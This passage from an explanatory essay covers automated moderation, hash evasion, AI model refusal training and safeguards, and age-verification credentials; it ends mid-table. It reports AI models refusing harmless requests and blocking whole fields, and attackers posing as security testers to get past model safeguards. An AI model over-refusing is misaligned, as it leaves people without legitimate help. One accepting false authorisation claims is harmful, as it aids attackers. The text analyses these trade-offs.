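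Facebook had also made detection simpler by banning the footage even in news reports and in posts that condemned the attack. The ban then depended on whether a post contained the footage, which matching software can detect, and no longer on why someone shared it. As a result, people who wanted to denounce the violence, as Rosen acknowledged some did, could not show it.

Current software still misses many altered copies. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) set thresholds so that unrelated images would match about once in ten million comparisons. At those thresholds, the best detectors, trained on data restricted to non-commercial use, recognised up to 75.5 percent of altered images. The best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65 percent. The benchmark was about tracing where images came from, so its mix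 of alterations may not resemble what moderators face.

A platform compares every upload with its whole library, so even an error rate of one in ten million comparisons can produce many false matches. If the library holds a million images and the errors are independent, about 10 percent of innocent uploads will match at least one image (1 − 0.9999999<sup>1,000,000</sup>). But real errors tend to cluster. Most of the false matches in the benchmark came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue, so a platform might see far fewer on holiday photos and far more on advertisements.

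Deliberate evasion is a harder test than ordinary editing. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight hashes that use neural networks. Attackers who knew exactly how the system worked avoided a match 98.6 percent of the time on average, and those without inside knowledge did so 20.6 percent of the time. A new defence cut these rates to 11.8 and 1.3 percent, but made some hashes worse at recognising images after ordinary edits.

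In this defence, the platform compares many slightly distorted versions of the two images and takes the majority result. It also makes an invisible change to each image before publishing it, so that later copies are easier to recognise. This change doesn't help with images that are already circulating elsewhere, as many abuse images are.

### Classifiers built from language models

A language model can interpret the sentence around a slur, which AutoMod largely failed to do. Shukla and colleagues gave several models Twitch's guidelines but no labelled examples, and the models identified hateful messages better than AutoMod did. Language models can also read a whole conversation, whereas the surrounding chat made no difference to AutoMod in the researchers' test. It blocked the same 35 messages when 100 hateful messages appeared alone as when the researchers mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

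The surrounding conversation matters most for detecting grooming, in which an adult gradually wins a child's trust and each message may look innocent. Kaushik and Hasan recorded about 2 million Roblox messages as players saw them after filtering. The filter had masked parts of about 4 percent of the messages. It caught isolated explicit terms but missed harm that developed over many messages. A language model that read the chat in blocks of 50 messages flagged 7,254 of 38,856 blocks (19 percent) as unsafe. The researchers checked flagged material only until they stopped finding new kinds of harm, so this figure includes an unknown number of false alarms.

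Roblox filters billions of messages a day, and running a large model on all of them would be expensive. A filter that waits for the fiftieth message before deciding also can't block the earlier ones. Users will adapt to language models too. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right videos on TikTok, predicts that better detection will push people towards less explicit hate, including hate conveyed through their choice of soundtrack.

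### Medical photographs and war footage

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as child abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The New York Times, which called him Mark, reported in August 2022 that the police had searched the contents of his account and concluded that no crime had occurred, but that Google still refused to restore the account.

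Matching against known images would not have flagged Mark, because his pictures were new. But it would also miss every newly made abuse image, which is why Google uses a classifier. The classifier presumably detected a child's genitals correctly. The photographs were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, which the images didn't show. Google's human reviewers did not correct the mistake. The company told the newspaper that paediatricians had trained the reviewers to look for rashes or redness, and that they had seen none. The police investigator, who had access to Mark's messages and searches, reached a different conclusion.

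Nobody outside Google knows how often this happens. The newspaper found one other father with a similar story. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021. If one in a thousand of those closures was a mistake, about 270 people lost their email, photographs and contacts.

War footage causes similar errors because a militia may post a video of a killing to attract recruits and an investigator may post the same video as evidence. In August 2017, the International Criminal Court relied heavily on videos from social media when it issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli. That month, the Syrian Archive and other groups that preserve such material complained that YouTube's new software for detecting extremism had removed thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria. YouTube restored some of them.

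In 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts it had cited as evidence in its reports and found that 11 percent had disappeared, though users may have deleted some of them. It could check only posts that someone had already recorded, and faster filters leave less time to record them. When BBC journalists uploaded four clips of attacks on civilians in Ukraine in 2023, Instagram removed three within a minute.

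### Whether retraining and human review keep up

Platforms reply that they constantly retrain their software and that people review the difficult cases. This works best when the content alone determines whether a post is prohibited. Facebook could add each new version of the Christchurch video it found to its library to help catch further copies, and its *Update on New Zealand* (2019) describes sharing more than 800 versions with other companies through a joint database. Edits gave the people spreading the video more time, but each edit stopped working once somebody found it.

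Retraining a filter achieves less when context determines whether a post is prohibited. Several of the creators interviewed in 2022 noticed that TikTok had begun to recognize "seggs" as a substitute for "sex". A filter that treats the two words alike may catch a pornographer who uses "seggs", but it also catches the sex educator again. It is no better at telling the two people apart than it was before, and both then look for another word.

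Human reviewers can judge context if they have time and can see it. In 2019, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for more than two billion users. As Mark's case shows, a reviewer who has only the information the classifier had may repeat its mistake. Appeals can supply the missing facts if the reviewer is willing to consider them, but people appeal only if they know about the decision. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) notes that platforms increasingly show borderline posts to fewer people instead of removing them. An author who isn't notified may see only that the post was unpopular.

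### What removal counts leave out

TikTok reported removing about 189 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, roughly 0.7 percent of uploads, and finding 99 percent of them before any user complained. It restored about 7 million after further review.

The 99 percent is the share of removed videos that TikTok found before anyone complained, not the share of all prohibited videos that it caught. Suppose that users upload 1,000 prohibited videos. The platform finds and removes 495 by itself, removes 5 more after complaints and never notices the other 500. It can truthfully report 99 percent, although half of the prohibited videos are still online.

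A change in the number of removals also does not necessarily mean that users are posting more or less prohibited content. Facebook acted on about 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest quarterly figure since 2018. In January, its owner Meta had relaxed its rules on hate speech and announced that it would stop searching automatically for less serious violations, so the number would probably have fallen even if users had posted as much hatred as before.

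Meta also estimates "prevalence", the share of all views that go to prohibited posts, by having people label a sample. This is a better measure because the sample includes posts that the software missed. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025. But the labellers apply Meta's own rules and, like the software, may overlook coded language. A threat that only its victim reads also counts as just one view.

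Independent research can reveal what platforms' own figures omit. For example, after platforms had removed millions of accounts under Australia's age limit, the regulator's survey showed how many children under 16 still had accounts. Searching a platform for prohibited posts is less informative. For *Digital mental health and hidden support*, Martínez-Pastor, Blanco-Ruiz and Feijóo (2025) collected 400 TikTok posts about self-harm and found that 97.5 percent of the accounts that posted them were still active. They could collect only posts that TikTok had not removed, so the figure doesn't show what share of such posts TikTok catches.

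In a fairer test, outside reviewers would judge a random sample of everything users tried to post, including what the platform blocked or removed. That would reveal both the prohibited posts that stayed online and the permitted ones that were blocked or removed. In cases like Mark's, the reviewers would also have to ask the person who took the picture.

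## Judging whether a request to an AI model is harmful

Unlike an image filter, an AI model that receives an ambiguous request can ask what the answer is for. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model tends to ask such questions earlier in a conversation than previous models did. But the reply is only text, so someone who plans to misuse the answer can type the same reply as someone who doesn't.

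### The same question from different people

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the largest dose of a common painkiller that an adult can safely take in a day. A nurse might ask this to check a prescription, while someone else might ask because they want to poison a relative. Both could send the same message, and a model with no other information would have to treat them alike. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* calls such questions "dual-use", meaning that the asker's intent is unclear and the information could serve good or bad ends.

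The harm also depends on how much the answer adds to what the asker can already find out. Manufacturers print the maximum dose on the packet, so a poisoner gains almost nothing by hearing it from a chatbot. Refusing would inconvenience the nurse and do very little to protect the relative. The answer would do more harm if it gave the poisoner information that would otherwise take months of specialist work to find.

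Let *p* be the probability that the asker means harm, *g* the value of the answer to an honest asker, and *d* the extra damage that the answer lets a malicious asker do. Answering is better than refusing whenever

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pd*.

This restates the earlier threshold formula. If one asker in 100 means harm, a model should answer as long as *d* is less than 99 times *g*. For the dose on the packet, *d* is so small that answering makes sense even when many askers are suspect. For advice on growing a dangerous virus, *d* could be millions of times *g*, so even a tiny *p* would justify a refusal.

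### How models learn to refuse

Companies teach a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. A model receives a request together with the company's written policy on the topic, and produces reasoning and an answer. Another model removes the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains its model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. Later, during reinforcement learning, the model answers many more requests and a scoring system rewards good answers. For older models such as o3, this system rewarded refusals of harmful requests.

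This training makes a model's response depend heavily on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two questions about lighting fireworks from a distance, which asked for exactly the same information in slightly different words. It answered one in full technical detail and refused the other in a single sentence. In its written reasoning, it treated the question it answered as a design calculation and the one it refused as a request for dangerous instructions. Neither question said what the asker wanted to do, so it is hard to think of a sensible policy that would justify both responses.

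Alarming words have a similar effect. *XSTest* (2023), an early collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, showed that several leading models of the time refused many of them. One version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed the question of how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. If the correct response to nearly every training request containing "kill" is to refuse, a model can earn its reward by refusing whenever the word appears, much as Twitch's AutoMod relied on slurs.

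Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse more harmless ones too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a Python program. Honest users are less likely to notice the opposite mistake, which is answering a harmful request because its dull technical language contains none of the words the model has learned to avoid. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites earlier findings that safety training centred on refusals can be shallow and brittle for this kind of reason.

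### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Companies also run separate classifiers that look for forbidden material in users' requests and the model's responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage screen for cybersecurity. A "probe" reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags conversations that look related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block a request. On most interfaces, an older and less capable Claude model answers the blocked request instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback".

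A request's topic is much easier to detect than its purpose. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology, in effect using the topic as a proxy for danger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why a narrower rule was hard to write. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Many of a medical researcher's questions could therefore also come from someone developing a weapon.

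Anthropic accepted many wrongful blocks because it thought misuse could be catastrophic, and the formula supports that choice when *d* is enormous. The schedule also mattered. Anthropic said that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block let it launch sooner, but much of the burden fell on biologists and people with questions about their lab results.

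Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. The system still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably harmless but look like dangerous ones.

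In cybersecurity, Anthropic uses a cleverer proxy, which is the form of the code. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but its safeguards block the same work on compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies usually ship. This helps separate defenders from attackers because defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. The proxy is also weaker for open-source software, because attackers can download the source code as easily as defenders can.

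### How often models refuse harmless requests

Current models do far better than Llama 2 did. Anthropic tests each model in seven languages on clearly harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. It runs the tests once on the model alone and once with the standing instructions it receives on Claude.ai. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model helped with and the share of harmless ones it refused.

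| Model | Helped with harmful: bare | Helped with harmful: Claude.ai | Refused harmless: bare | Refused harmless: Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |

For every model, the website's instructions reduced one kind of error and increased the other, as changing the threshold would. But on the website, Fable 5.1 made fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet 5. A different threshold alone can't explain that, so Fable 5.1 must be better at telling the two kinds of request apart, at least on these tests.

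Even if a model refuses only 0.34 percent of harmless requests, most of its refusals can be mistakes, for the same reason that most of the men flagged in the earlier army example were civilians. If 100 out of 100,000 sensitive requests are harmful, a model with Fable 5.1's rates on the website would refuse nearly all of those 100 and about 340 harmless ones.

These tests also left out the separate classifiers, which caused most of the complaints about Fable 5. Estimates of how often the classifiers interfered vary widely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says they did so in under 5 percent of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, complicated jobs, and that the testing company Vals AI saw it refuse nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.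 All three figures could be right, because most sessions don't involve biology or cybersecurity, so the average across all users can be low even if the model refuses most questions in those fields.

Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The September update was to cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60 percent per session for some users. Such a reduction doesn't show how many of the remaining interventions are mistakes. If a classifier blocked 1,000 biology questions a day before an 85 percent cut, it would still block 150, and anywhere from none to all of those might be dangerous.

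Models have made less progress with other kinds of input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept speech, using harmless queries that sound harmful. Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced, wrongly refused 66 percent on average, and two other models refused more than 45 percent. The queries were meant to be difficult, so ordinary users would not experience these rates.

### Claims about who is asking

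Every model in *AOR-Bench* made fewer wrongful refusals on average when the researchers also supplied a written description of the background. Honest users give similar background when they explain themselves. For example, a nurse might mention her job after a chatbot refuses to discuss doses, but the model has no way to check what she types.

Suppose that one in 100 people who ask a certain question means harm. Half of the honest askers mention a professional reason, but only a tenth of the malicious ones do. Among people who give a reason, only 0.2 percent mean harm, so the claim is good evidence of honesty. Now suppose that the model starts answering everyone who gives a reason, and all the malicious askers learn to give one while the honest ones behave as before. Among people who give a reason, the share who mean harm rises to 2 percent, twice the share among all askers, so the claim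 is now slight evidence of bad intent.

This has already happened in a real attack. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had posed as legitimate security testers.

A model that ignored all such claims would refuse the nurse however well she explained herself. Anthropic found that the newer Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The company no longer relies on what users say about themselves when granting access to its most sensitive capabilities, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for verified access.

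### Harmless requests that serve a harmful project

A request can also be harmless by itself but part of something harmful. Anthropic tests for this with conversations about political influence campaigns. A simulated user asks for help with ordinary jobs, such as editing copy or sorting posts, and only gradually reveals that the work supports a network of invented citizens. Thousands of marketing assistants need the same help every day, so a classifier that blocked every such request would nearly always be wrong. The harm comes from the plan that connects the jobs, which may not appear in any single message.

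In these tests, Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and the false account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Those items have few honest uses, so this is a sensible place to stop. Other projects may contain no item with so few honest uses. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks on known software flaws from Fable 5.1 and never got one from that model alone. In four sessions, however, answers that Anthropic's policy allows contributed to a working attack when combined with material from elsewhere.

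Judging the whole conversation gives a model more information, which helps if the model uses it well. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what a user wanted, and sometimes abandoned a limit it had already set. Without added instructions, the model avoided harmful answers to single messages about suicide and self-harm 99.3 percent of the time. In long conversations on the subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60 percent of cases, or 94 percent with the website's instructions. The long test is stricter because one poor reply fails the whole conversation, but a person in distress may well have a long conversation.

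A company can also judge an account over weeks. OpenAI has worked on safeguards that assess several conversations together. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Several requests from one account can be much stronger evidence of harmful intent than a single request. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone with a harmful project, and such people are five times as likely as others to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account is harmful is still only 0.05 percent. After requests of five different kinds, each five times as common among harmful accounts, the chance rises to 24 percent if the requests are independent.

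The five kinds of request often won't be independent, though. A professional security tester might make all five in a morning because of her job, and the system would count that one innocent fact five times. Account-level judgement is therefore likely to make its worst mistakes about the specialists who most need the model. Even at 24 percent, about three out of four flagged accounts are innocent.

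Reading a user's requests together also requires the company to keep them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Fable must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a month of questions reveals far more than any one of them. Someone who knows that a system reads their questions together may not ask about an overdose, even if they are a parent who has just found an empty packet. Mark, whose medical photographs Google mistook for abuse, knew that he had lost his account, but users who are wrongly flagged without being told can't correct the mistake.

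### Judging the answer instead of the asker

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called "safe completions" with GPT-5. It puts less weight on who is asking and more on what the model writes. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative, rather than just between full compliance and refusal.

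In the reinforcement-learning stage, each answer receives a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two. A complete set of dangerous instructions scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness has a reward of 0.6. Multiplying the scores is a little more lenient than the strict adherence to policy that Yuan and colleagues describe as the aim. An answer that slightly breaks the policy, with 0.7 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, would have a reward of 0.63, which is higher than the safe overview's.

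OpenAI changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether a user was seeking instructions for something illegal to whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. Under the new test, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a practical guide.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT users and used another AI model to grade the answers. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In a separate comparison, human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers and 85 percent of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of pairs and o3 more helpful in 32 percent.

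GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model, so the training method can't explain all of its gains. A cleaner experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe completions still improved safety on dual-use prompts, but made little difference on malicious prompts overall and did slightly worse on those about illegal activity.

The method also made failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

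In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose by far the most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of this gain probably came from more informative refusals, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety education 2 and a concrete alternative 3. When asked the fireworks question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the figures, recommended the relevant standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a template with no numbers in it. This answer would count as a refusal under the instructions for human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of wrongful refusals, which define a refusal to include answers that seem helpful but withhold the core information.

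An invented example shows why the method works and where it stops working. Suppose the three possible answers to a question have these values.

| Answer | Value to an honest asker | Extra damage by a malicious asker | Best if the share of malicious askers is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 10 | 1,000 | Below 0.4% |
| General overview | 6 | 50 | 0.4% to 11% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | Above 11% |

A model that can only answer fully or refuse should switch to refusing when about 1 percent of askers are malicious. If the model can also give the overview, it should do so instead of answering fully between 0.4 and 1 percent, which makes it safer, and instead of refusing between 1 and 11 percent, which makes it more helpful. This fits OpenAI's finding that safety and helpfulness can rise together.

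But the right answer depends on who is asking. OpenAI's policy partly accounts for this by having the model refuse anyone who states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, but people who don't state their purpose still get the overview.

The same answer can also be more harmful to one person than to another. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such answers as failures. The advice could prevent an infection or a death if the person will inject anyway, but it might make the first attempt easier for someone who is still hesitating. A grader who sees only the answer can't tell which effect it will have.

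Safe completions help least when honest users need the same details as malicious ones. If the overview in the table is worth only 1 to an honest asker instead of 6, it is the best choice only when about 0.9 to 2 percent of askers are malicious. A chemist who hopes to turn another snake venom into a medicine already knows what an overview would tell her. For questions like hers, the company mostly has to choose between a full answer and a refusal, and the better choice depends on what share of the people asking are chemists.

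## Issued credentials in place of appearance

An AI company can check a chemist's identity and employer beforehand and give her account permission to ask a question, rather than guess from the wording whether a chemist wrote it. Similarly, a barman can read a driving licence instead of judging a customer's age by his face. Both rely on a credential, a token by which an authority vouches for someone's status. The authority checks once that the person qualifies, so everyone else only has to check the token.

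Frowning or drawing on a moustache can't change the birth date in a passport. But a teenager can pass a credential check without looking older if he borrows, buys or steals a credential that lists an older age, or misleads the authority into issuing him one.

### How a phone can prove "over 18" and nothing else

In April 2026 the European Commission presented an app with which people can prove their age to websites. The European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* sets out the procedure, and the blog post *Using Government IDs for Age Assurance*, from Educated Guesswork, explains the cryptography that such systems generally use. Together they give roughly these steps:

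1. The user installs the app, and the phone creates two linked numbers called keys. The private key stays inside a tamper-resistant chip, while the public key can go to anyone.
2. The user proves their age to an issuer that their government has approved, for example by scanning a passport or through a bank that already knows their birth date.
3. The issuer signs a short statement that the holder of that public key is over 18. Only the issuer can produce this digital signature, but anyone can check it.
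4. When the user visits a restricted website, the site sends the phone a request with a new random number in it.
5. The user approves the request. The phone signs the random number with its private key and returns the result along with the credential.
6. The site checks that an approved issuer signed the credential and that the phone's answer fits the public key.

The random number stops anyone from reusing a recorded answer. The chip makes it hard for an adult to hand out copies of the private key.

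The signed statement contains no name or birth date, so the site never receives either. But it receives the same signature and public key at every visit, so two sites that compared their records could recognise the same person, and if one had her name, the other could learn it. A phone can avoid this by using a fresh credential each time. According to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app*, iPhone users were to receive these credentials in batches in April. Even with fresh credentials, the issuer could still match its own records against a site's.

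A zero-knowledge proof closes that gap by convincing somebody that a statement is true without giving them any other information. Suppose a phone's secret is 7, and it has published 13, the remainder when 2<sup>7</sup> is divided by 23. With numbers hundreds of digits long, there is no publicly known practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from the published number to the secret. To prove it has the secret, the phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2<sup>3</sup>, which is 8. The site replies with a random challenge, say 4. The phone answers with 3 + 4 × 7 = 31. The site checks that 2<sup>31</sup> and 8 × 13<sup>4</sup> leave the same remainder when divided by 23, and both leave 6. Without the 7, the phone could have answered correctly only by luck. The site can't work out the 7 from the 31 because it doesn't have the random 3.

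An age proof uses more elaborate mathematics to prove a longer statement: the phone has a credential that would pass every check in step 6. The site never receives the credential, so it has nothing to compare with anyone else's records. The software is hard to write correctly, and Educated Guesswork notes that flaws in some earlier systems let people prove things that were false.

Even a flawless proof shows only that a phone with a valid credential answered the request. It doesn't show who was holding the phone, whether that person is the one using the website, or whether the issuer issued the credential correctly.

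### What Europe and California have built so far

The August 2026 revision of the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* required zero-knowledge proofs, with the ordinary credential as a fallback. An earlier version had only recommended them, which EDRi criticized in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, wrote that August that the proofs worked only in a demonstration build, not in the released app.

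Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain are piloting the EU's age verification app. The Commission recommends that every member state offer at least one suitable tool by 31 December 2026, but Inside Privacy, a legal blog, points out that the recommendation isn't binding. In June, PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* found that the other twenty member states had given no timeline of their own.

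The app may soon matter much more, because on 17 September the Commission proposed a Kids Act that would ban children under 13 from social media and require parental supervision until 15 (Reuters, 2026, *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*). Age checks would also extend to app stores, games and AI services (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*). None of this was in force in November (Šimková, 2026, *EU chce zakázat sociální sítě do 13 let*). The app's specification focuses on proving that someone is over 18, and allows other ages only where a suitable way to enrol exists. Proving that someone is 13 could be harder, since fewer children than adults have a bank account or a phone contract in their own name.

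California's token is much simpler. Under AB 1043, due to take effect in January 2027, whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the operating system passes an age bracket to apps that request it. Techlore, a privacy site, calls the operating system under this law a "persistent identity signal broker". The law doesn't require a document, so the signal still depends on a typed-in birth date. That date may be more reliable when a parent sets up a nine-year-old's first tablet, because the parent has little reason to lie. But a 15-year-old setting up his own phone has good reason to lie, and doing so once sends the wrong bracket to every app that requests it.

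A good credential also has no effect on a site that doesn't request it. Reuters described an Australian trial in which platforms did not request proof of age for any of 50 test accounts that declared an age of 16.

### Borrowed, bought and relayed tokens

In January 2026 the gaming platform Roblox began requiring users to complete an age check, usually a face scan, before they could use its chat. The result stays attached to the account and determines which age groups the user can talk to, so the account itself serves as the credential. Wired reported that within days, eBay sellers were offering accounts that had passed the check for as little as $4, including some classed as belonging to children as young as nine. eBay said it was removing the listings. According to The Next Web, two child-safety groups, Fairplay and NCOSE, later described the resale market in a complaint to the US Federal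 Trade Commission. The listings show asking prices but not the number of buyers, so nobody outside these companies can say how common such sales are.

The worrying buyer of an account classed as a nine-year-old's is an adult who wants to talk to children, which the check was supposed to prevent. A child who wants more freedom has no use for such an account. Children may even be less careful with someone the platform has placed in their own age group. The price is also a rough measure of how well the token works, and four dollars will deter hardly anyone.

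Most people who borrow someone else's proof of age probably don't pay for it. Roblox acknowledged that some parents had done the face scan for their children, whose accounts were then classed as over 21. Some Australian parents did the same. The EU app may make such help easier, since a parent only has to scan a code on the child's screen instead of putting their own face in front of the camera.

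The security researcher Paul Moore showed that the lender doesn't have to be present. As he told TechRadar for *First your age, next your identity*, he first built a copy of the EU app that skipped the identity check, and websites accepted its answers. In July 2026 he built a tool that forwarded a website's request to a phone somewhere else, which returned a genuine proof within seconds. The August revision addresses the copied app by having the issuer check that a request comes from an authentic app. Forwarding is much harder to stop because everything the website receives is genuine.

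A Commission spokesperson replied that it also relies on parents, and that the app is meant to prevent "unintended exposure". That answer is fair in the case of a ten-year-old who follows a link without knowing where it leads, but poor in the case of a 15-year-old who has been planning all week to get an account.

Ordinary privacy protection makes lending harder to detect, since a site that can't recognise a credential can't tell when forty people are using it. Educated Guesswork describes a partial remedy called a nullifier. With each proof, the phone sends a code computed from its private key, the name of the site, the current month, and a counter from 1 to a limit *N*. The same four inputs always give the same code, and the proof shows that the phone computed it correctly. On use *N* + 1 the phone has to repeat a code, and the site refuses it. Different sites receive different codes, so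 they still can't compare records.

If *N* is 5, an adult who visits a site once a month could also let in four other people, and do the same at every other site. The limit therefore works best against dealers. In a hypothetical example from Educated Guesswork, extracting a phone's key costs $500 and each key can serve five people, so the dealer must charge each at least $100. A social network could set a low limit because it needs only one proof per account. A pornography site without accounts may need a proof at every visit, so its limit must be high. Any limit that honest adults could live with would still allow one of them to briefly lend a phone to a younger brother.

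### Emblems that a machine can check

In the hypothetical ambush described earlier, the vehicles in the false medical convoy carried digital signatures that matched a register of protected vehicles. Whether an army can prevent such an attack depends on how the enemy obtained the signatures. Good cryptography stops forgery, but it doesn't stop an enemy from using a transmitter taken from a captured ambulance or putting its own genuine emblem on a truck full of drones.

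The Red Cross is developing a signed digital emblem to mark the servers of hospitals and aid agencies as protected by the law of armed conflict. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the project's operational phase began on 9 July. Only a prototype exists so far, the Authentic Digital Emblem, which ETH Zurich helped to create. It still needs testing, standardisation and approval, and nobody has settled who would certify that an organisation is humanitarian. In November the Red Cross was presenting the project at a conference in Wuzhen, China, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

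Unlike an age check, which a person must pass to get in, the digital emblem works only if an attacker chooses to look for it. The Zurich computer scientists Felix Linker and David Basin, who published the design in 2023, therefore wanted attackers to be able to look without revealing themselves. A military hacker would probably not check for an emblem if doing so exposed his operation. The emblem can help him avoid attacking a hospital by mistake, but it can't restrain a criminal gang, and it might show the gang which servers belong to an organisation desperate to get them back.

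Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose something similar for hospitals and medical units that autonomous weapons might strike. A hospital would transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would locate the signal's source, look up its position in a database of protected sites, and exchange signals with a radio tag at the hospital. If everything matched, it would break off the attack. If the weapon couldn't reach the database, a person might have to decide. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could jam the hospital's signal or flood the area with false ones. Storage is also a problem, since a standard digital certificate takes up one or two kilobytes and a simple radio tag holds about one.

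Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering can't carry a radar beacon, so Hinck and colleagues suggest tagging weapons instead and treating anyone without a tag as protected. Hospital staff want to keep their emblem, but a fighter would want to pull the tag off his rifle because he could gain protection that way.

In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, although the charity had given the military its coordinates. According to the military's investigation, the crew mistook the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized, and had no list of protected sites available. A beacon that signaled the aircraft directly might have saved those people. But a beacon also gives away its position, which makes things worse when the enemy targets hospitals deliberately. Hinck and colleagues also mention a hospital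 in al-Atareb, Syria, that was attacked in 2021 despite having shared its location. Aid workers in Syria had come to suspect that government and Russian forces were using such information to choose targets.

The value of a beacon depends on how many attacks are mistakes and on whether the enemy already knows where the hospital is. Transmitting reveals little about a large city hospital but a great deal about a field station hidden in a wood. Armies sometimes cover the red cross on vehicles near the front for the same reason, to avoid revealing their position.

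Misuse of an invisible emblem is also hard to document. Anyone can photograph a red cross painted on an ammunition truck, but a drone may never report that it turned away from a radio signal, and its owners may never learn whether the sender was entitled to use it. However, an authority could revoke a digital emblem, which it can't do with a painted one. Hinck and colleagues even consider revoking every emblem of a side that cheats. The wounded on that side would still be legally protected, because an emblem only signals protection they already have. A weapon that treated a missing emblem as permission to fire would make unlawful attacks far more often than one that ignored emblems and looked for stretchers.

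### When the facts change after the check

Someone who has turned 18 will never be 17 again. Most other statuses can end while the token is still valid.

| Credential | What the issuer checks | How it can become false |
|---|---|---|
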